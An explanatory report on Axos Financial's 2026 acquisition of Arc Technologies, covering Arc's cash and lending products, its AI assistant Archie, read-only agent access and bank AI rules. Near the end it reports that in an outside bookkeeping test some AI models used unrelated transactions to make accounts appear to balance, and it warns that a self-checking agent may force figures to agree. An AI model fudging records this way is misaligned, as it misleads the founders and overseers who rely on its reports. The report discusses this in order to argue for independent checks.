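# Axos Financial's acquisition of Arc Technologies

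## What did Axos agree to buy, and who are the two companies?

On July 7, 2026, Axos Financial announced that it had agreed to buy Arc Technologies. The purchase closed later that month, and neither company disclosed the price. Axos is a US bank group that serves its customers online, without branches. Arc is a fintech, and most of its customers are young technology companies. Fintechs are technology companies that sell financial services, usually without their own bank charter (the government licence to operate as a bank).

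### The agreement and the closing

Axos Financial and Arc Technologies signed a definitive agreement, which is a binding contract, according to PYMNTS's *Axos Aims to Expand AI-Powered Financial Services With Arc Acquisition*. The legal buyer is Axos Nevada Holding, a subsidiary of Axos Financial, Bacudo (2026) reported in *Axos Financial buys Arc Technologies in digital push*. Both companies expected the deal to close in July, subject to customary conditions.

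On Axos Financial's (2026) July 30 results call, chief executive Greg Garrabrants told investors that the deal had closed "a few weeks ago". He gave no exact date, but the call took place only 23 days after the announcement, so the deal probably closed within about two weeks of being announced. Deals for chartered banks, or for large blocks of their deposits, take longer because regulators have to approve them.

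Axos has not disclosed the price. On the same call, Kyle Peterson, an analyst at the investment bank Needham & Company, said Axos had described Arc as immaterial to its results. US securities rules require a listed company to publish the terms of an acquisition only when the deal is large enough to matter to its investors. The lack of disclosure therefore suggests that the price is small relative to the value of Axos's shares, which was $5.58 billion at the end of July according to StockStory's *Axos Financial’s (NYSE:AX) Q2 CY2026* (2026), though that still leaves a wide range. Management said Arc adds about $1 million a month in running costs.

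### Axos

Axos began as Bank of Internet USA in 1999 and took its present name in 2018, according to StockStory. The credit rating agency KBRA dates the bank to 2000, most likely because the founders formed the company in 1999 and opened the bank the next year. The bank is based in San Diego, while its parent company lists a Las Vegas address.

The group had $30.0 billion of assets and $24.6 billion of deposits on June 30, 2026, the end of its financial year, and earned $490.4 million over the year, according to Quartr's *Axos Financial (AX) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That makes it a mid-sized bank by US standards. The largest US banks have trillions of dollars in assets, and Axos's shares are in the S&P SmallCap 600, an index of smaller listed companies.

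The group has three arms. Consumer banking offers savings accounts, checking accounts and mortgages to households nationwide. Commercial banking lends to businesses, property investors and investment funds, and manages their cash. The securities arm's main company, Axos Clearing, settles trades and holds securities for smaller brokerages and investment advisers, while Axos Invest gives individuals automated investment advice. At the end of June, the securities arm held or administered $47.8 billion of assets, which belong to clients and are not part of Axos's own $30.0 billion of assets. Spare cash in the clients' accounts goes to the bank, which held about $1.2 billion of it as deposits.

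Axos has no branches, which keeps costs down, and KBRA credits this and the bank's use of technology for making it more efficient than similarly rated peers. The usual measure is the efficiency ratio, which is a bank's non-interest expense (running costs such as pay and technology) divided by its revenue. In the year to June 2026, the ratio for Axos's banking business was 42.2%, meaning it spent about 42 cents on running costs for each dollar of revenue. The ratio for the whole group was worse in the final quarter, at 54.2%, partly because of a $21 million charge for a legal matter in the clearing business.

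Axos has no branches, so it has to find deposits in other ways. Consumers and small businesses supply 57% of its deposits. Another 20% comes from larger commercial and institutional clients, including those that use Axos for treasury management, and most of the rest comes from specialist lending clients, firms that act as fiduciaries, and the securities arm. Axos also buys deposits and businesses from other companies. Banking Dive, a trade news site, counted roughly a dozen acquisitions in ten years, four of them in the ten months to July 2026.

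### Arc

Arc was founded in 2021 and has offices in San Francisco and New York. It offers technology and growth companies a single online platform for managing cash, finding loans and automating finance work with AI. Companies find loans through its debt marketplace, which connects them with third-party lenders. The Next Web's *Axos buys AI fintech Arc Technologies* describes Arc as "AI-native", a label that reflects its marketing more than what its software can do. In *Arc is joining Axos*, Arc's co-founder and chief executive, Nick Lombardo, presents the sale as a way to combine Arc's software with "direct banking infrastructure". Arc had no such infrastructure of its own, since it held no bank charter and its customers' deposits were held at other institutions.

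### Charters, deposits and treasury management

A bank charter lets a company take deposits and lend as a bank. In the United States, a federal agency or a state grants the charter. Many companies without one lend or transmit payments under narrower state licences, but they may not take deposits. A chartered bank can also apply for deposit insurance and for an account at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The account connects the bank directly to the main payment systems. In exchange for its charter, a bank must undergo regular examinations and maintain capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A fintech that wants to offer accounts without a charter needs a partner bank, a chartered bank that holds the fintech customers' money.

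Banks want deposits because they are a cheap way to fund loans. The deposit spread is what a bank earns on deposited money minus what the deposit costs it. Suppose a startup keeps $1 million at Axos in an account that pays 3% interest (a rate chosen for the example), and Axos lends the money out. Axos's loans yielded 7.4% on average in the quarter to June 2026. At that rate the bank collects $74,000 in a year, pays the startup $30,000 and keeps $44,000, a spread of 4.4 percentage points. Running costs and loan losses come out of that $44,000. Axos wrote off loans at an annual rate of 0.25% that quarter, which would be $2,500 on this loan.

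If the same $1 million sits in a checking account that pays no interest, the bank keeps the full $74,000 before losses and costs. This is why bankers value businesses' operating accounts, which often pay little or no interest. Axos had over $3.8 billion of interest-free deposits at the end of June, around 15% of its total deposits, and management told investors that it wants more, including from small businesses and treasury management.

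A bank would earn somewhat less than in this example, because it keeps part of the money in cash or in safe securities that earn less than loans. Banks do not usually publish a spread for each deposit. The closest figure they report is the net interest margin, which is all the interest a bank earns minus all the interest it pays, as a share of its interest-earning assets. Axos's margin was 4.54% in the June quarter.

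Depositors want to know that their money will be there. Through deposit insurance, the US government guarantees bank deposits up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per ownership category. An ownership category is a legal form of holding, such as an individual, joint or retirement account. Someone with $250,000 in savings and another $250,000 in a retirement account at the same bank is insured for both amounts. A company normally can't increase its coverage by opening more accounts at the same bank, because they are counted together.

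The $250,000 limit on deposit insurance is low for a startup that has just raised money. If a company keeps $5 million in one bank and the bank fails, it could lose some of the $4.75 million that isn't insured. It can avoid this by spreading the cash over twenty banks, which some services do automatically. Lombardo says Arc hopes to offer more options for expanded insured deposits under Axos. At Axos, 85% of deposits are either insured or backed by collateral, which leaves roughly $3.7 billion with neither protection.

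Treasury management is the set of services a business uses to hold, move, control and invest its cash. The same startup with $5 million might keep enough in a checking account to cover the next few months of payroll and put the rest into short-term government debt, which pays interest and carries little risk. It needs to send wires to suppliers, some of them abroad. It also needs entitlements, the account settings that decide what each employee may see, approve or spend. These could let an office manager pay a $200 bill but require two executives to approve a $200,000 transfer. A large corporation has a department for this work, but at a startup one person with a spreadsheet may do it all. Arc sells its software to startups of that kind.

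### Arc among Axos's purchases of 2026

On the July call, Garrabrants counted Arc among the year's "three separate deposit-related acquisitions". In the other two, Axos bought deposits from banks that no longer wanted them.

The first involved Jenius Bank, an online bank owned by the American arm of the Japanese group Sumitomo Mitsui. Its owner announced in January that it would wind the business down, and Axos agreed in February to take over the deposits. Axos Financial's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, records that the transfer took place on May 2 and covered all of Jenius's US consumer deposits, about $2.3 billion. The deposits were held in just over 56,000 accounts, averaging around $41,000 each.

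A deposit is a debt that a bank owes its customer, so a bank that takes over deposits also takes over the debt, and the seller gives it cash to match. Axos therefore received cash from Jenius, less a negotiated premium, which was the price Axos paid. If the premium had been 1%, for instance, Axos would have received $2.277 billion in cash and taken on $2.3 billion of obligations, paying $23 million for the chance to earn the difference between what its loans yield and what the deposits cost.

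The second purchase was smaller than first reported. In April, Axos agreed to buy a portfolio of individual retirement accounts from Capital One, one of the largest US banks. The portfolio, which Banking Dive put at $3.2 billion, consisted of savings accounts and certificates of deposit, which pay a fixed rate for a fixed term. Regulators approved the transfer in May, and it took place on September 21. Only about $1.9 billion moved, according to secwatch.observer's *Axos Bank completes $1.9B IRA deposit acquisition from Capital One* (2026), a machine-written summary of Axos's filing. The reason for the $1.3 billion difference is unclear. Savers could withdraw money while the transfer was pending, and some certificates will have matured in those five months, which may explain part of it. The summary also says Axos paid cash, the reverse of the Jenius deal, but this is probably a machine's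 misreading of the filing.

Axos needs this money because its lending is growing quickly. It added more than $3.5 billion of loans in the year to June, excluding acquisitions. Management expects growth in the low to mid-teens percent over the next year. Deposits rose 17.9%, or about $3.7 billion, in the year to June, and the Jenius balances equal roughly three-fifths of that increase. Axos used some of the Jenius money to repay temporary borrowing and set the rest aside for new loans. It has also begun to sell other products to the Jenius customers, and by late July it had opened more than 3,400 checking accounts for them.

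The Arc deal is a deposit purchase only in a limited sense. Axos acquired software, the connections Arc had built to other companies' systems, and a team of engineers, product staff and salespeople. No block of deposits changed hands at the closing. But Arc has some influence over where its customers keep their cash, and Axos Financial's management told analysts that some of the deposits Arc controls at other institutions "will eventually flow over". The amount and timing depend on work that still had to be done as of July.

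A closer precedent is Verdant Commercial Capital, an equipment lender with its own staff and customers that Axos bought in September 2025 for $43.5 million. Axos's banking and service fees rose to $36.8 million in the June quarter of 2026, from $9.5 million a year earlier, and management named Verdant as the main cause. But equipment lending and leasing is familiar work for a bank, and Verdant's business began to bring in income almost at once. Axos has to connect Arc's software to its own systems before it can get most of the benefits it hopes for.

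## What had Arc built by the time it was sold, and why did it sell?

Arc started in 2021 as a lender to software startups. By the time Axos bought it, Arc mostly sold cash management, and its customers borrowed largely from other lenders. It had announced only $31 million in equity funding, none of it after August 2022, and was unprofitable.

### A lender to software companies

Don Muir, Nick Lombardo and Raven Jiang founded Arc while at Stanford's business school. Muir became chief executive. He and Lombardo had worked in private equity and investment banking in New York, and Jiang was a software engineer. In *The Launch of Arc*, Muir describes starting the company in a living room in Menlo Park while the pandemic kept the campus shut. The founders joined Y Combinator, a programme that invests in very young startups and coaches them, and finished it in March 2022. Y Combinator introduced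 them to hundreds of software founders, and companies from the programme are still among Arc's customers.

Arc's first product, Arc Advance, paid software companies now for revenue they expected later. In a hypothetical case, if a company's subscribers will pay it $100,000 over the next year, Arc might pay the company $93,000 today and collect the $100,000 as it comes in. Founders could raise cash this way without selling shares. Muir wrote that this also avoided the insolvency risk of debt. That overstates the benefit, because a company that has already spent next year's revenue can still run out of money.

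Arc needed money to make these advances. In January 2022 it announced $161 million of funding, of which $150 million was a credit facility that Arc could advance to customers but had to repay. The other $11 million was equity, which Arc could spend on staff and software. Arc named no single lead investor for this first round, though it listed the venture capital firm NFX first. The credit probably came from Atalaya, a backer that specialises in lending.

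In August 2022, Arc announced a second equity round of $20 million, led by the venture capital firm Left Lane Capital. This brought its total funding to $181 million, a figure Arc kept quoting for years, but only $31 million of it was equity.

By then, Arc had also begun to hold customers' cash. In June 2022, it launched Arc Treasury, an account built with the payments company Stripe. In January 2023, it added Advance Plus, longer-term financing that let one customer pay only interest for the first six months.

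### Silicon Valley Bank's failure

Silicon Valley Bank was the main bank for US startups and a leading lender to them. On March 8, 2023, it disclosed a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and said it needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. Many startups had kept far more there than deposit insurance covers.

Some of them moved to Arc, but how many is unclear. According to Future Nexus' *In the banking crisis' wake, Arc launches Arc Gold* (2023), which relied on an interview with Muir, Arc's deposit volumes rose fifteenfold and the company received over 500 applications for "hundreds of millions of dollars" in financing. Contrary Research gives a lower figure for payroll financing alone: 500 startups sought more than $150 million. The fifteenfold rise may be less dramatic than it sounds, because Arc had been taking deposits for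 only nine months and did not say how much it held before the crisis.

Outside evidence suggests that Arc gained much less than its larger rivals. Brewster (2023), in *Mercury has attracted over $2 billion in deposits since SVB fell*, named Arc alongside Mercury and Brex, two other fintechs for startups, as having a "huge influx of customers". Mercury took in over $2 billion within weeks and Brex added 3,000 customers in one week, but Brewster gave no figure for Arc. Kruze Consulting, an accounting firm for startups, counted where its clients went when they left Silicon Valley Bank. The Basis Point's *How much of SVB deposits did startup banks vs. big banks get?* reports that 61% opened accounts at big banks and 29% at startup-focused ones. Mercury's 20% and Brex's 9% make up that entire 29%, so Arc can't have been a common choice among Kruze's clients, though they are only one sample.

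The failure had a clearer effect on what Arc sold. On March 15 it launched Arc Gold, which spread a customer's cash across several banks to insure up to $2.75 million of it and put the rest into money market funds and Treasury bills (short-term US government debt). In an interview with O'Donnell (2024) in *Navigating turbulent waters*, Muir said the team built the insurance features within days because customers kept asking for them.

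In September 2023 Arc began offering venture debt, which is loans to startups that have already raised venture capital. Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and their smaller peers had held over 70% of that market, according to Muir in *Arc Launches Venture Debt To Serve Explosive Demand From VC-Backed Banking Clients*. Four months later Arc opened a debt marketplace, Arc Capital Markets, so that other lenders could fill the gap those banks had left.

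Muir has explained the marketplace in two ways. At its launch, Muir told Banking Dive that new lenders had entered the market after the bank failures but had trouble reaching startups. In September 2025, while launching an AI company, Muir instead traced the idea in *Introducing F2* to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, which suggested that software could assess borrowers on a much larger scale. Both explanations may be true. Arc also had a more practical reason, since it had little equity and a marketplace operator doesn't need to lend its own money.

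Arc was already moving into cash management, and the bank's failure sped that up. Arc moved into venture debt in direct response to the gap that the failed banks left.

### Cash management

Arc's business account works much like a bank account. A company can send wires and ordinary transfers, give employees debit cards and set a spending limit on each card. Stripe provides the accounts and Fifth Third Bank holds the money, according to *Arc review* (2026), which Founderpath, a competing lender, compiled from Arc's public pages and company filings.

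Arc's other cash product, the Arc Treasury account, is for money a company won't need soon. The startup with $5 million from the earlier example could set a rule that keeps $1 million in its business account and moves anything above that into the Treasury account. There it can buy Treasury bills, money market funds or other mutual funds, or leave cash in a sweep, which spreads the money over several banks to keep it insured. Arc's *Put your idle cash to work* advertises up to $2.5 million of insurance this way.

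On Axos Financial's July call, Garrabrants said Arc had taken some customers' excess deposits, "pushed them into treasuries" and charged a fee. The fee is hard to see because Arc quotes yields after deducting it. In October 2026 Arc's price list advertised yields of up to 3.57% on its basic plan, 3.97% on Premium and 4.02% on Enterprise. An undated version of the same list, *Choose the right plan for your business*, has 3.51%, 3.91% and 3.96%. The gaps between plans are the same in both versions, most likely because Arc deducts a fixed fee for each plan from similar investments.

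If so, customers on the basic plan pay at least 0.45% a year, which would be in line with the 0.15% to 0.60% charged by Rho, a rival. Arc would earn $18,000 a year at that rate on the startup's $4 million. It would need $1 billion of such balances to earn $4.5 million a year, so the business is only lucrative at a large scale.

Cash that an Arc customer puts into Treasury bills is no longer a deposit, so a bank that owns Arc can't lend it out. Garrabrants acknowledged that Axos still had to work out this problem.

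Arc also has smaller sources of income. Premium and Enterprise customers pay an annual membership. Merchants pay a fee on every card purchase, and fintechs usually receive part of it from the bank that issues the card. Arc gives customers back 1% to 2% of their card spending, which probably uses up much of its share of the fee.

### The debt marketplace

A software company that wants to borrow $5 million, for example, fills in one application, connects its accounting software and bank accounts to Arc, and uploads its documents. Arc's software, which has come to rely on AI, uses this data to estimate how much the company could borrow, at what price and for how long. It also lists lenders that might be interested, according to a March announcement (Arc, 2025).

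The company then receives nonbinding indicative terms, which took one to five business days when the marketplace opened. Arc defined these in its launch post as its own prediction of at least one offer the company would probably get. The company decides which lenders to meet, and Arc presents it to them. Interested lenders send term sheets for the loans they would make, which the company can compare side by side while Arc helps it negotiate.

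Once the company accepts an offer, the lender can pay the loan into an Arc account covered by a control agreement, which typically lets the lender take over the account if the borrower defaults. Arc also automates the regular reports the lender requires.

Borrowers pay Arc nothing until they accept a loan, when they owe a finder's fee. Banking Dive reported this in January 2024 as a "1-2% monthly fee", but "monthly" is probably a mistake. A monthly fee of that size would add 12 to 24 percentage points a year to the cost of a loan. For comparison, Founderpath's own term loans start at 15% interest. A one-time fee of 1% to 2% is more plausible, and would be $50,000 to $100,000 on the $5 million loan. Founderpath found no published rate in October 2026.

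The marketplace also brought in customers for cash management. At launch, Arc halved its marketplace fees for companies with an active cash account, and Premium members still pay a reduced fee. Muir told Banking Dive that most companies that came for a loan also signed up for cash management. When a borrower leaves the loan money in an Arc account, Arc can earn money on that balance too.

This is a safer business than Arc Advance, because the outside lender takes the loss if a borrower doesn't repay. But Arc earns a fee only when a deal closes. Arc may not have given up its older kind of financing entirely. It still advertises Arc Advance, under the name Working Capital, but doesn't say who provides the money.

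### How big was Arc?

Nearly all the figures on Arc's size come from Arc or its founders, including those in *Arc builds the next generation of cash management*, a customer story published by Stripe, an Arc supplier. Arc announced customer counts and growth rates but no totals for deposits, revenue or completed loans.

| Date | What Arc or its founders claimed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | More than 100 startups on the platform | Muir |
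| August 2022 | More than 1,000 startups, and "tens of millions" of dollars advanced | Arc |
| March 2023 | Deposit volumes up fifteenfold | Future Nexus |
| January 2024 | About 100 lenders, and $500 million of loan applications in 72 hours | Banking Dive |
| After a change of partner bank in 2024 | Assets up more than 40% in three months | Stripe |
| September 2025 | About 300 lenders, and "tens of billions" of dollars in loan applications | Muir |

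Some of Arc's claims can't be taken at face value. In August 2022 it said its revenue had grown by 250% each month since late 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Startup Arc Technologies raises $20M* (2022). At that rate, revenue of $1,000 a month would grow to more than $22 million a month in eight months. In September 2025 Arc said it served "thousands" of technology companies (Arc, 2025), but it had already used that word in its August 2022 announcement, a few paragraphs after giving the number as just over 1,000.

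The loan figures are also open to doubt. In the same month, F2 (2025), the AI company that Muir had split off from Arc, described Arc's marketplace as a "~$10 billion debt placement business". If lenders had made $10 billion of loans through Arc, a 1% fee would have brought in $100 million, more than three times all the equity Arc had raised. Arc was unprofitable and short of funding, so it is unlikely to have earned that much. The $10 billion is probably the amount companies asked to borrow, and they may have borrowed far less.

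### Two accounts of the sale

Lombardo presented the sale to customers as the next step in a plan. Lombardo said five years of building Arc had taught the company that customers are best served when software and banking infrastructure "work together as one system". Some services were "structurally harder" for Arc to offer on its own, Lombardo said, including directly integrated bank accounts, more insured deposits, better international transfers and a full range of commercial loans. The announcement did not mention Arc's finances.

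Three weeks later, Garrabrants told investors more bluntly that Arc "weren't profitable", though they were earning fees, and "just didn't have the funding" to bring the platform to as many customers as Axos could.

Both executives had reasons to explain the sale as they did. Lombardo needed to reassure companies that kept their cash with Arc, and news of losses would have worried most of them. Garrabrants wanted investors to believe that Arc had a good product and lacked only the money and customers that Axos could supply. The two accounts are compatible, but the public record better supports the one about money.

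Arc announced no equity round after August 2022, nearly four years before the sale. The $31 million it had announced raising would last about two and a half years at the $1 million a month that Arc now adds to Axos's costs. Arc must therefore have covered part of its costs from fees, spent less in earlier years or raised money without announcing it.

In September 2025, Arc spun off F2, which had begun inside Arc as AI software for the marketplace's lenders, and nearly 50 of Arc's investors put $10 million into the new company. Muir left to run F2 and kept a seat on Arc's board, while Lombardo took over as Arc's chief executive. Lombardo said in *An Update From Our Founders* that the split would let both companies move faster. Arc said the split also strengthened its finances, which is plausible if F2 had been expensive to run. On the same day, Arc launched Archie, an AI assistant for its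 cash management customers. Less than ten months later, Arc agreed to sell itself to Axos, and the deal closed on July 20, 2026, according to Founderpath.

Some evidence also supports Lombardo's account. In September 2023 Arc offered up to $5 million of deposit insurance through its network of banks, but by October 2026 the limit was $2.5 million. The reason for the cut is unclear, but Arc depended on other institutions to provide the service. The Next Web similarly argued that fintechs in general tend to struggle once they need a licence or cheap deposits.

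Arc's lack of a charter was also connected to its lack of money. Without one, it could not earn a deposit spread. It had to borrow from investors to lend, and it could earn only fees and any interest its partners passed on from customers' cash. Neither chief executive said whether Arc had tried to raise more equity before it sold.

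## What does Arc's AI do, and how well is it known to work?

Arc's main AI product is Archie, an assistant that answers a company's questions about its own finances. Arc also lets customers connect outside AI agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to their Arc data. Arc's documentation describes no way for any of these tools to move money. Arc has published one test of the technology behind Archie, from about 2024, but it covered a different kind of work. There appears to be no independent test.

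### Archie

Arc calls Archie a "CFO agent", after the chief financial officer who runs a company's finances. An administrator of a customer's Arc account connects the company's accounting software, such as QuickBooks or Xero, and types in a question. Crow's *Archie*, a help article for Arc's customers, gives examples such as how long the company's cash will last at the current rate of spending (its runway), what its largest expense was last quarter, and whether it has paid any supplier more than usual. Archie looks up the figures, does the calculation, and gives an answer with its method and the records it used. It can also draw charts and write reports.

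When Archie launched in September 2025, this was all it did. In *Meet Archie*, Lombardo promised monitoring, alerts and custom reports by the end of the year. The alerts would warn a company that it was spending faster than usual, that customers were paying late, or that it might break a condition of a loan. By February 2026, Arc's product page advertised all of these as current features.

The help article describes a narrower product and doesn't mention alerts. In it, Archie reads only accounting software, while the product page also offers connections to banking and spending systems. The article has no date, so it may be old. But Arc had overstated Archie's reach before. Its launch announcement described analysis of "accounting, banking, and spend data", while Lombardo's post about the launch mentioned only the accounting system and said wider coverage would come later.

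The difference matters because accounting records often lag behind the bank account. A bill that a company paid yesterday may not appear in its books until the bookkeeper closes the month.

Arc does not name the AI model that Archie uses. In *Building Arc Intelligence*, Kazdagli, then Arc's chief technology officer, wrote only that Arc built the underlying system on "foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that usually come from another company.

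### Connecting an outside agent

Customers who prefer another AI can install the Arc CLI, a program that agents operate with text commands. It lets Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex read the company's balances, transactions, invoices and investments, including bank data that Archie may not see. According to Arc's *Connect your AI agent*, a person signs in through a browser, passes a second identity check if asked, and enters an eight-digit code to approve the connection. The agent can then see whatever that person has permission to see.

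A company can instead create an API key, a long password for software. The key doesn't expire unless the company sets an expiration date. Arc advises customers to keep keys out of AI chats, but in *Developer Platform (API & CLI)* it tells users of one agent, Claude Cowork, to paste the key into the chat and treat the conversation as sensitive. A thief with the key could read the company's financial records but not take its money.

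Arc supplies the agents with written instructions, called skills, for common jobs such as adding up cash or analysing spending. One skill estimates which customers still owe money. Arc's invoices don't record whether the customer has paid, so the agent matches invoices to incoming payments. A customer who pays two invoices with one transfer could easily make the estimate wrong.

### Can the AI move money?

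The Next Web wrote that Arc's "agentic finance" software moves money. Arc's payment service does, but it is separate from the AI. Crow's *Arc CLI* states that a connected agent cannot start transfers or change account settings, and Arc still described the connection as read-only at the end of November 2026. The help article on Archie lists no payment function, though it doesn't explicitly rule one out.

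| Feature | Status in late 2026 | Can it move money? |
|---|---|---|
| Archie's answers, charts and reports | Available | No payment function listed |
| Archie's monitoring, alerts and scheduled reports | Advertised, but missing from the help article | No payment function listed |
| Access for agents that can run commands | Available | No |
| One-click connector for ChatGPT, Claude.ai and Slack | Promised, no date | No |
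| "AI-driven financial stack automations" with Axos | Promised, no date | Not stated |

Arc describes the connector in *MCP (coming soon)*. The last row comes from Lombardo's post announcing the sale and is the only one that might involve payments.

For now, people start the payments, and Arc's approval rules apply to them. According to Resta's *Dual Approvals*, a company can set an amount above which a second administrator has to approve a payment. With a $10,000 threshold and two administrators, either one could send $9,000 alone but would need the other's approval to send $12,000. Other employees need an administrator's approval to send any money outside the company. If the company has only one administrator, that person can send any amount without approval. This is a gap for small startups, where a single founder may well be the only administrator.

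### A forecast that is three months too long

Approval rules apply to payments, so they can't catch an error in a forecast. Suppose a company has $3 million in cash and spends $250,000 a month more than it takes in, so its cash will last 12 months. If an agent misses $50,000 of monthly costs, it will calculate net spending of $200,000 and report 15 months. A founder who plans to start raising money six months before the cash runs out would then start after month nine, with three months left.

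The agent could miss the $50,000 in several ways, and each needs a different check.

An agent might read only part of a company's transaction list. The Arc CLI returns 25 transactions at a time by default and 100 at most. If the company made 140 payments last month and the agent stopped after the first 100, the other 40 could easily contain $50,000 of costs. Arc instructs agents to read to the end of the list and never to calculate a total from part of it. An agent might not follow these instructions, but ordinary software could check whether the agent had reached the last page.

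The books might also be out of date because the link to the accounting software has stopped working. One of Arc's skills has the agent check this link before it quotes any figures from the books.

A harder case is a cost recorded in the wrong place. A bookkeeper might have entered $50,000 of contractors' pay as an equipment purchase, so that it doesn't appear among the month's expenses. Even with the link working and everything read, Archie's sources would include only what it had counted. It would show its method and those sources, as it always does, and they would all be genuine, but the reader would have to notice that the contractors' pay was missing.

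Comparing the answer with the change in the bank balance would catch all three errors. If the company began last month with $3.25 million and ended it with $3 million, it spent $250,000 more than it took in, whatever the books show. If the agent reports $200,000, the other $50,000 is unexplained. The comparison has to exclude new investment and loans and cover every account, including cash moved into Treasury bills. The Arc CLI can list a customer's accounts at other banks, but it apparently doesn't show their balances, so someone may have to add those by hand.

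Even the bank balance can fail to reflect a cost that hasn't come due. If the company pays $600,000 for insurance every January, or $50,000 a month on average, none of that will show up in its balance between July and December. An agent that averages the last six months will report 15 months of runway, and last month's bank statement will seem to confirm it, so someone has to know about the bill to spot the error.

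### Arc's own test

Arc first built its AI to help lenders assess borrowers on the debt marketplace. Kazdagli describes a coordinating agent that plans a task and hands parts of it to specialised agents, some for numbers and others for text. It revises the plan as results come in, then rates its confidence in the answer. If confidence is low, it can decline to answer or ask for human review. Lombardo says the same core technology runs Archie, although the help article doesn't mention confidence ratings.

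In Arc's test, the system completed 96% of tasks with high confidence and got more than 99% of those right. At those rates, 1,000 tasks would produce 960 confident answers, up to nine of them wrong, and leave 40 tasks for a person to check. The confident wrong answers matter most because the user gets no warning about them.

That would be a very good result, but there are several reasons to doubt that it carries over to Archie. Arc's staff wrote the test questions, and its software scored the answers with help from a language model. Kazdagli doesn't give the number of tasks. Arc also used its test cases to improve the system, and a system tends to do better on cases it was tuned on than on new ones, a danger Kazdagli acknowledged. The tasks came from private lending, where a lender studies a set of documents supplied by the borrower. Archie works from a startup's live accounts, which may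 be incomplete.

Arc also compared its system with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on three sample tasks, and reported that its own did far better. One task was to find a company's total cash by reading several documents and picking out the most recent figure. GPT-4o is long out of date, so the comparison is little help in judging whether Archie is better than the agents that customers can connect to Arc themselves.

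The other public evidence is about speed, and comes from a customer Arc chose to quote in its launch announcement. The chief executive of ReadyOn said Archie gave answers in seconds that used to take hours.

### Tests of other finance agents

One of the best-known outside tests of AI agents on similar work is the Finance Agent Benchmark from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. According to Fintool's *Why General AI Falls Short in Finance*, Vals AI developed it with Stanford researchers and a large international bank. It has 537 expert-written questions in nine categories, from looking up a figure to building a financial model. The agent has to find its answers in listed US companies' regulatory filings. Most of the documents date from 2024, so that models were less likely to have seen them in training.

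When Vals AI published its first results in 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% of the questions correctly. Fintool later reported 90% for its own product and 55% for Anthropic's Claude. Fintool sells finance AI, so it benefits from showing that gap. These scores are for older models, and current ones are probably much better.

If Fintool's figures are even roughly right, they support part of Arc's case, that specialised tools for finding and reading financial data can add a lot to a general model, but they don't show that Arc's tools do this. The benchmark also uses public filings, which follow standard formats and have often been checked by auditors. A startup's books are smaller but messier, and the answer to a question about them may depend on something nobody wrote down.

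Penrose, an accounting software startup, ran a test in July 2025 that was closer to a startup's daily work. It gave several leading models the records of a real software company, had them close a year of its books one month at a time, and compared the results with a human accountant's. The best models' figures were close to the accountant's at first but diverged as early mistakes carried over into later months. Some models also used unrelated transactions to make the accounts appear to balance.

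Those models are also out of date, but the second kind of error is relevant to the cash forecast. An agent that both makes the forecast and compares it with the bank balance may find a way to make the two agree, so it is safer for a person or a separate program to compare them. The first kind of error is less of a problem for Archie, which only reads the books. But if a company uses other AI software to keep its books, Archie will repeat any mistakes that software makes.

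None of these scores can be turned into an accuracy rate for Archie, because Arc hasn't named the model or published current test results. Arc or Axos could measure Archie's accuracy fairly cheaply by asking it several hundred questions about past months, where accountants have already settled the answers, and counting how often it is wrong without warning the user.

### What bank supervisors expect

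Arc now belongs to a bank group, so bank supervisors have more say over its software. But the main US guidance on models excludes the kind of AI that Archie uses.

On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers statistical models, such as those that estimate loan losses. Under it, banks should test a model before relying on it, have independent experts challenge it, and keep comparing its results with actual outcomes. The same applies to models they buy, even if the supplier won't reveal how they work.

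The guidance excludes generative AI (which produces text and other content) and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for them. However, it would cover the loan estimates in Arc's debt marketplace if they come from conventional statistics.

Regulators expect the guidance to matter most to groups with over $30 billion of assets. Axos had almost exactly that much at the end of June and has since taken on Capital One's retirement deposits, so it is probably slightly above the threshold. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

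The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises federally chartered banks such as Axos's, has begun to address the gap. In April, its *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The Daily Record (2026) noted in June that such a request creates no new rules.

The OCC (2026) has also given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in payments, credit decisions and customer service. Examiners are to look at each system's permitted uses, testing, suppliers and records for auditors. They are also to look at human control, which can mean that a person approves each action or watches and can step in. The framework sorts systems by risk, and an agent that sends payments would presumably rank well above one that answers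 questions. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cited six people who said regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

The framework is for banks, and Axos bought Arc through a subsidiary of its parent company. Arc may therefore be a sister company of the bank, under a parent that the Federal Reserve supervises. The bank has no AI product of this kind for its own clients. If it offered them Arc's software, it would still be responsible for it, because the same three regulators said in June 2023 guidance that banks are responsible for work they give to other companies, including affiliates.

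### Who pays for a mistake?

Supervisors can make a bank fix its controls, but their guidance doesn't entitle a customer to compensation. That depends on contracts and payments law.

A company that runs short of cash because of a bad forecast would probably bear the loss itself. Software contracts usually limit what the supplier owes for wrong results, and Arc tells customers to review Archie's method and sources before making critical decisions.

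Payment rules protect businesses less than consumers. The federal rules that limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers don't cover business accounts. State law, under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, governs wires and many other transfers that a business sends. The bank normally has to refund a payment that the business didn't authorise. But the business usually bears the loss if it had agreed to a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code sent to a phone, and the bank followed it in good faith. The business can get its money back if it proves that the thief didn't get in through its own staff or systems.

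A mistaken payment is different, because the business did authorise it. If an employee types $100,000 instead of $10,000, the company normally has to recover the extra $90,000 from whoever received it.

These rules predate AI agents, and it is uncertain how courts would apply them. If a company gives an agent the power to pay bills and the agent sends $100,000 by mistake, a court would probably treat the payment as the company's own. The result should be different if the company approves a $10,000 payment and the bank's software sends $100,000. The company ordered only $10,000, so the bank would have to try to recover the other $90,000 from the recipient.

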